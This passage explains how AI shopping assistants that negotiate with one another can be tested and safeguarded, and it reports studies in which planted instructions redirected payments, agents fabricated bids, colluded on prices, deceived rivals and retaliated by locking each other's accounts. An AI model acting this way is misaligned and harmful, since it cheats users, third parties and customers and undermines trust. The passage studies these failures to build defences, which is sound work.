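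The CMA can act on such cases. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. This gives Maya some protection from retailers and providers of consumer assistants when she shops for herself. It protects her much less when she buys for her shop, and consumer law doesn't make Tom liable for having had the better negotiator. If both are private individuals, they have to rely on their contract, the law of mistake and whatever cancellation rules the marketplace chose.

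## Testing assistants against each other and choosing safeguards

Contract and consumer law help only after a bad sale. The developer of Tom's assistant could catch many of these problems earlier by having it negotiate with other assistants over imaginary goods. Hammond and colleagues complained in early 2025 that developers test AI systems "in isolation" even though the systems will soon interact. By testing the assistant alone, the developer can check that it writes a clear listing and never sells below Tom's limit, but not whether buyers' assistants will talk it down to that limit every time.

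### The test, step by step

The tester begins by listing the encounters the assistant will have and the harm each could lead to. An assistant that sells used goods, for example, will haggle with buyers' assistants, which can lead to exploitation, and agree on pickup times, which can lead to miscoordination. It will answer complaints, which can escalate, and watch what other sellers charge, which can lead to collusion. For each encounter, the tester also notes whether the user would see the result before it becomes final.

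The tester then chooses counterparts. Six kinds are worth having, because each helps find problems that the others tend to miss:

| Counterpart | Problems it helps find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | Errors both sides make together; tacit collusion | Habits match too well |
| Other companies' models | Clashing conventions; poor bargaining | Results date with every release |
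| Weaker model | Harm to other people's users | May fail in ways no current product does |
| Stronger model | Losses to the assistant's own user | Next year's counterparts may be stronger still |
| Hostile assistant | Planted instructions; false claims | Only as inventive as its author |
| People | Slow or ambiguous replies; changes of mind | Expensive, so few repetitions |

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), is a good source of tricks for the hostile assistant. The study compared honest business descriptions with ones containing fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business.

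Each simulated user also needs goals that the other side can't see, and the tester should fix them before the run starts. Bansal and colleagues gave every customer a few dishes to order, one or two requirements such as parking, and a value for getting exactly that:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

A customer's gain is the meal's value times its fit, minus the price paid. The value is twice the usual price, and fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who requires parking and whose meal usually costs $11 therefore gains $12 from a suitable one at $10, but loses $10 if the restaurant has no parking.

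A tester who knows these goals can calculate the best possible result and see how far the assistants fall short. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that result when given a shortlist of the three best matches. When an ordinary keyword search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 4% with GPT-4o.

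Real users are rarely this precise about what they want, so in some runs testers should give the assistant only a short, vague brief and keep the full goals for scoring.

A test with a single sale can reveal a bad price, but not harms that develop over repeated encounters, such as retaliation, a price floor among sellers, or a counterpart gradually learning the user's limit. Bansal and colleagues note that the assistants in their market did not learn from earlier trades. Testers who add repeated encounters should end each series at a random point, because a known final round gives assistants a reason to cheat.

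Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 sales without a failure, the rate could still be about 3%, or more than one failure a day on average for an assistant that closes forty deals a day.

Finally, the tester records how each run affected both users and any third parties, including runs that ended without a deal. The tester can then calculate agreement rates, shares of the surplus and overcharges. Scoring only one side can reward behaviour that harms others. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 set a profit record in Andon Labs' simulated vending business while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Part of that profit probably came at the expense of suppliers, competitors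 and customers. TechRepublic cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business.

### Why copies of the same model mislead

Testing an assistant against a copy of itself is cheap and needs no access to a competitor's model. It also answers a real question, since two users will often have the same assistant. But it can't separate skill at buying from skill at selling. Suppose the buyer's share of the surplus, in per cent, depends on the buyer's skill *b* and the seller's skill *s*:

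buyer's share = 50 + *b* − *s*

Model A is a strong buyer and an average seller, with *b* = 20 and *s* = 0. Model B is an average buyer and a poor seller, with *b* = 0 and *s* = −20. When either model bargains with its own copy, the buyer gets 70% of the surplus. But against an average buyer, A keeps 50% for the seller and B keeps only 30%. Tom needs A, and he could not find out which one he has by testing it against copies of itself.

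Liang and Xu found that when Qwen models bargained with their own copies, the buyers took 70%. Pairings with other companies' models showed that this was partly because Qwen models sold poorly. Google's models split evenly with their own copies but were strong buyers against other companies' models, taking 67%.

Copies also share habits. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a game together, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to one another all chose the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. In tests between copies, these shared habits make assistants seem better at picking the same meeting time than they are, and worse at picking different times. Shared habits can also exaggerate collusion, as Keppo and colleagues' results with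 pairs of related models suggest.

Results on conflict are just as hard to apply to other combinations of models. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed they were being sabotaged and retaliated by locking each other's accounts and running programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A truce requires every agent to agree, so Mythos 5 might reach one much less often when the other agents are Opus 4.6.

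### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The section on multiple agents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers web research, programming tasks and the software that organises the agents. The contents list has no heading for assistants that represent different users. The largest safety gains the card reports are against planted instructions in coding, computer use and web browsing. Those gains may well carry over to instructions hidden in a message from another user's assistant, but a developer would have to check.

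The closest thing to a test of encounters between assistants is Andon Labs' vending simulation, one version of which has several models compete. According to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., Andon Labs described Claude Opus 4.6 as "highly motivated to win" and said its conduct included price collusion and deceiving other players. Anthropic's card for the model describes a broad alignment assessment that includes whether the model can tell when it is being tested. This matters here because a model might bargain more honestly if it suspects a test.

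Later models did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer price cartels and no deception, but also much lower earnings than with earlier Opus and Sonnet models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 then formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This comparison is only suggestive, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Andon Labs also notes that Fable 5 engaged with the other agents far more, which gave it more opportunities to collude. A company that builds a selling assistant on one of these models can't assume that earlier test results will hold after an update.

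### Remedies that pull against each other

Open communication helps assistants coordinate, as the scheduling and fishing experiments showed, but it also lets sellers' assistants fix prices. When Anthropic gave three to eight competing sellers a private channel, the sellers explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. With every direct channel removed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which buyers also need.

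One compromise is to let buyers' and sellers' assistants talk freely, give competing sellers no private channel, and monitor prices. Restricting what buyers and sellers can say to each other has side effects. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini, while results for Google's stronger models shifted towards the seller.

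*A cooperative disposition* avoids fights but makes an assistant easier to exploit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's low earnings in Tewolde and colleagues' games suggest. Trust can also be exploited. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

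In a second experiment, agents needed to trust each other to succeed. Four agents had to choose an option. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong one, and they could correct the mistake only by sharing facts that individual members held. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Telling agents to trust others less would help against the lying scout but hurt in this experiment. It makes more sense to have agents base their trust on evidence, such as a seller's record or a photograph of the goods.

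Cooperation between assistants can also harm people outside the agreement. According to Reece (2026), the models in the vending simulation were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, so if all three had kept to the $2.15 minimum, customers would have faced a working cartel.

*The power to commit* makes both deals and threats possible. Automatically enforced contracts did the most for cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, but an assistant that can bind itself can also commit first to an unfair price. Some commitments are safer because they depend on what others do, so they work poorly as threats. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. With an assurance contract, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter, pledges count only if enough other people pledge. An enforced final offer, such as "I can't go above $70", binds the assistant whatever the other side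 does. A marketplace could therefore offer escrow but refuse to enforce final offers.

*A shared model* removes clashes of convention like the one in Hammond and colleagues' driving test, but it also makes the assistants' errors coincide. Suppose each of two assistants misreads one listing in 50. If their errors are independent, both misread the same listing once in 2,500 cases, and when only one misreads it, the other can correct the mistake. If they always make the same errors, both misread it once in 50. Crowding is another problem. In an Anthropic experiment with a limited job queue, agents with no other way to coordinate kept resubmitting requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A common protocol could supply shared conventions without requiring everyone to use the same model.

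*Human approval* catches bad deals and loses good ones, and the balance depends on how bad the bad ones are. Suppose an assistant closes 100 deals, of which 98 gain its user $10 each and two lose $200 each, for a total of $580. If approval takes so long that 15 deals in 100 fall through, but the user catches half of the bad ones that remain, the total is $663:

83.3 × $10 − 0.85 × $200 = $663

If a bad deal costs only $50, the user makes $880 when deals don't need approval and about $790 when they do. Bansal and colleagues likewise suggest keeping people involved, particularly in high-stakes transactions.

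### Safeguards that no developer can supply alone

A developer can retrain its own assistant but can't make someone else's assistant identify itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent infrastructure" to mean systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with one another, and compares it to traffic lights rather than driving lessons. Some parts, such as tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions, are useful even if few adopt them. Identifiers and communication protocols are of little use until others recognise them.

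An **agent identifier** is a unique label for one running copy of an assistant. It can also carry information such as certificates or a confidential link to the person responsible. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes an agent that malfunctions and spams several websites. One site can block the agent's access key, but the agent can still move on to new sites. If the sites shared the agent's identifier, the new ones could recognise the agent.

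Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its own evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. Hugging Face could do so only after the two companies connected their investigations.

Developers would have to issue identifiers, and marketplaces would have to require them. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only in a dispute. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could also state how capable an agent is, so users could avoid agents stronger than their own. But if every user did this, only equally strong assistants would deal with each other, and a dishonest buyer could use the same certificates to find weak sellers. The reliability of certificates also depends on who issues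 them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe less trustworthy than sites without it.

**Shared logs.** Each developer usually sees only its own assistant's side of an encounter. A marketplace could store the messages, offers and acceptances where both users can read them, while each user's private instructions stay with their own provider. For deals by email, the two developers would need to agree on a log format. Somebody also has to act on reports of harm. Chan and colleagues found that no government or company is committed to responding to reports in existing public databases of AI incidents, and they expect agents to make it easier to flood such systems with false reports. Companies might be more willing to report their own failures if the reports were confidential, as in aviation.

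**Interaction protocols.** Bansal and colleagues' market allows five actions: searching, sending text, sending an order proposal with items and prices, paying for a particular proposal, and receiving messages. A sale closes only when the buyer's assistant pays for a specific proposal, so a message like "sounds good" can't be mistaken for acceptance. A similar rule for calendars would have stopped Rita from recording a call that Robert's assistant hadn't confirmed. Developers can add new actions, such as refunds, without rebuilding existing assistants.

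Developers on both sides have to adopt the same protocol, which favours large companies with existing customers. Those companies may also prefer closed systems, like Yelp, where a restaurant can't move its profile to Google. Chan and colleagues warn that a weak standard is hard to replace. For example, the internet's routing protocol lets any network claim to have a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version.

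**Marketplace rules.** A marketplace's operator can change its rules alone, which makes this the most practical of the five safeguards. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, assistants accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of answering first by collecting proposals for ten minutes and then showing them together. There is some reason to expect this to work, because most of the stronger models chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results, whatever their position. But one small model picked the third business more than half the time, so the operator should test the rule before adopting it and keep the list short.

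A marketplace could also reverse a sale if an independent check found that one assistant had hijacked the other. If reversals are too easy, users and developers may stop being careful, so Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms under which users bear some of the cost. Sellers who dislike reversals may move to a marketplace without them.

**Rules of conduct towards the other user.** An assistant acts for its own user, but a code could still require it to be honest with the person on the other side. A short version would forbid it to make false statements about the goods, invent competing bids, plant instructions for the other assistant or profit from an obvious slip, such as $8 typed for $80. The assistant could still keep its user's limit secret. The American Bar Association similarly bars lawyers from lying to others about material facts, although its guidance doesn't normally count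 a client's stated settlement position as such a fact. Fable 5 would have broken this code when it told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

Any developer could adopt such a code now, but its users might get worse deals than those of competitors whose assistants bluff. Opus 4.8 behaved honestly and earned little, which fits that worry, though results from one model aren't enough to establish that honesty was the cause. Marketplaces would probably have to require the code for access, or regulators would have to penalise developers that ignore it. Either would need logs to prove a breach and identifiers to trace it.

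### One complete risk-register entry

A risk register lists each known risk, how it is measured and the safeguard against it. For example, suppose Tom's assistant is selling a used phone. Tom would accept $120 and the buyer would pay up to $200, so the surplus is $80. The developer runs 100 test sales against a stronger model from another company. Ninety sales close at an average price of $140, which gives Tom 25% of the surplus. When the two models swap roles, the average price is $172 and the seller gets 65%. Half the difference between the two shares is 20 percentage points, so the stronger model gains its user about $16 a phone.

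The developer then adds a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that refers any price under $140 to Tom. In a second set of 100 sales, 84 close at an average price of $152.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encounter | Haggling over a used phone with a buyer's assistant of unknown make, on a resale site, in a single sale |
| Harm | The assistant gives up most of the surplus |
| Class | Exploitation; the sales that fall through are conflict |
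| Affected party | The seller; with the safeguard, also buyers who lose a sale |
| Measure | Seller's share with the models exchanged, over 100 sales each way, plus the share of sales that close |
| Safeguard | Prices under $140 go to the seller for approval; the marketplace keeps the offers |
| Remaining risk | Average price still $8 below an even split; six more failed sales per 100; no protection against slightly low prices above $140 |

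Whether this safeguard is worthwhile depends on whose gains count. With it, sellers like Tom gain $2,688 over 100 attempted sales instead of $1,800, while buyers gain $4,032 instead of $5,400. The combined gain falls by $480 because six phones go unsold even though both parties wanted to trade. Tom's developer would probably keep the rule, but a marketplace might prefer to give Tom longer to answer, which could recover some of those sales without lowering his price.

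The entry also needs a date and the versions of both models. If the assistant's provider or a buyer's provider releases an update, the developer has to run the 200 sales again. Someone should then read a sample of the transcripts, because a higher average price could also mean that the assistant has started to lie about the battery.
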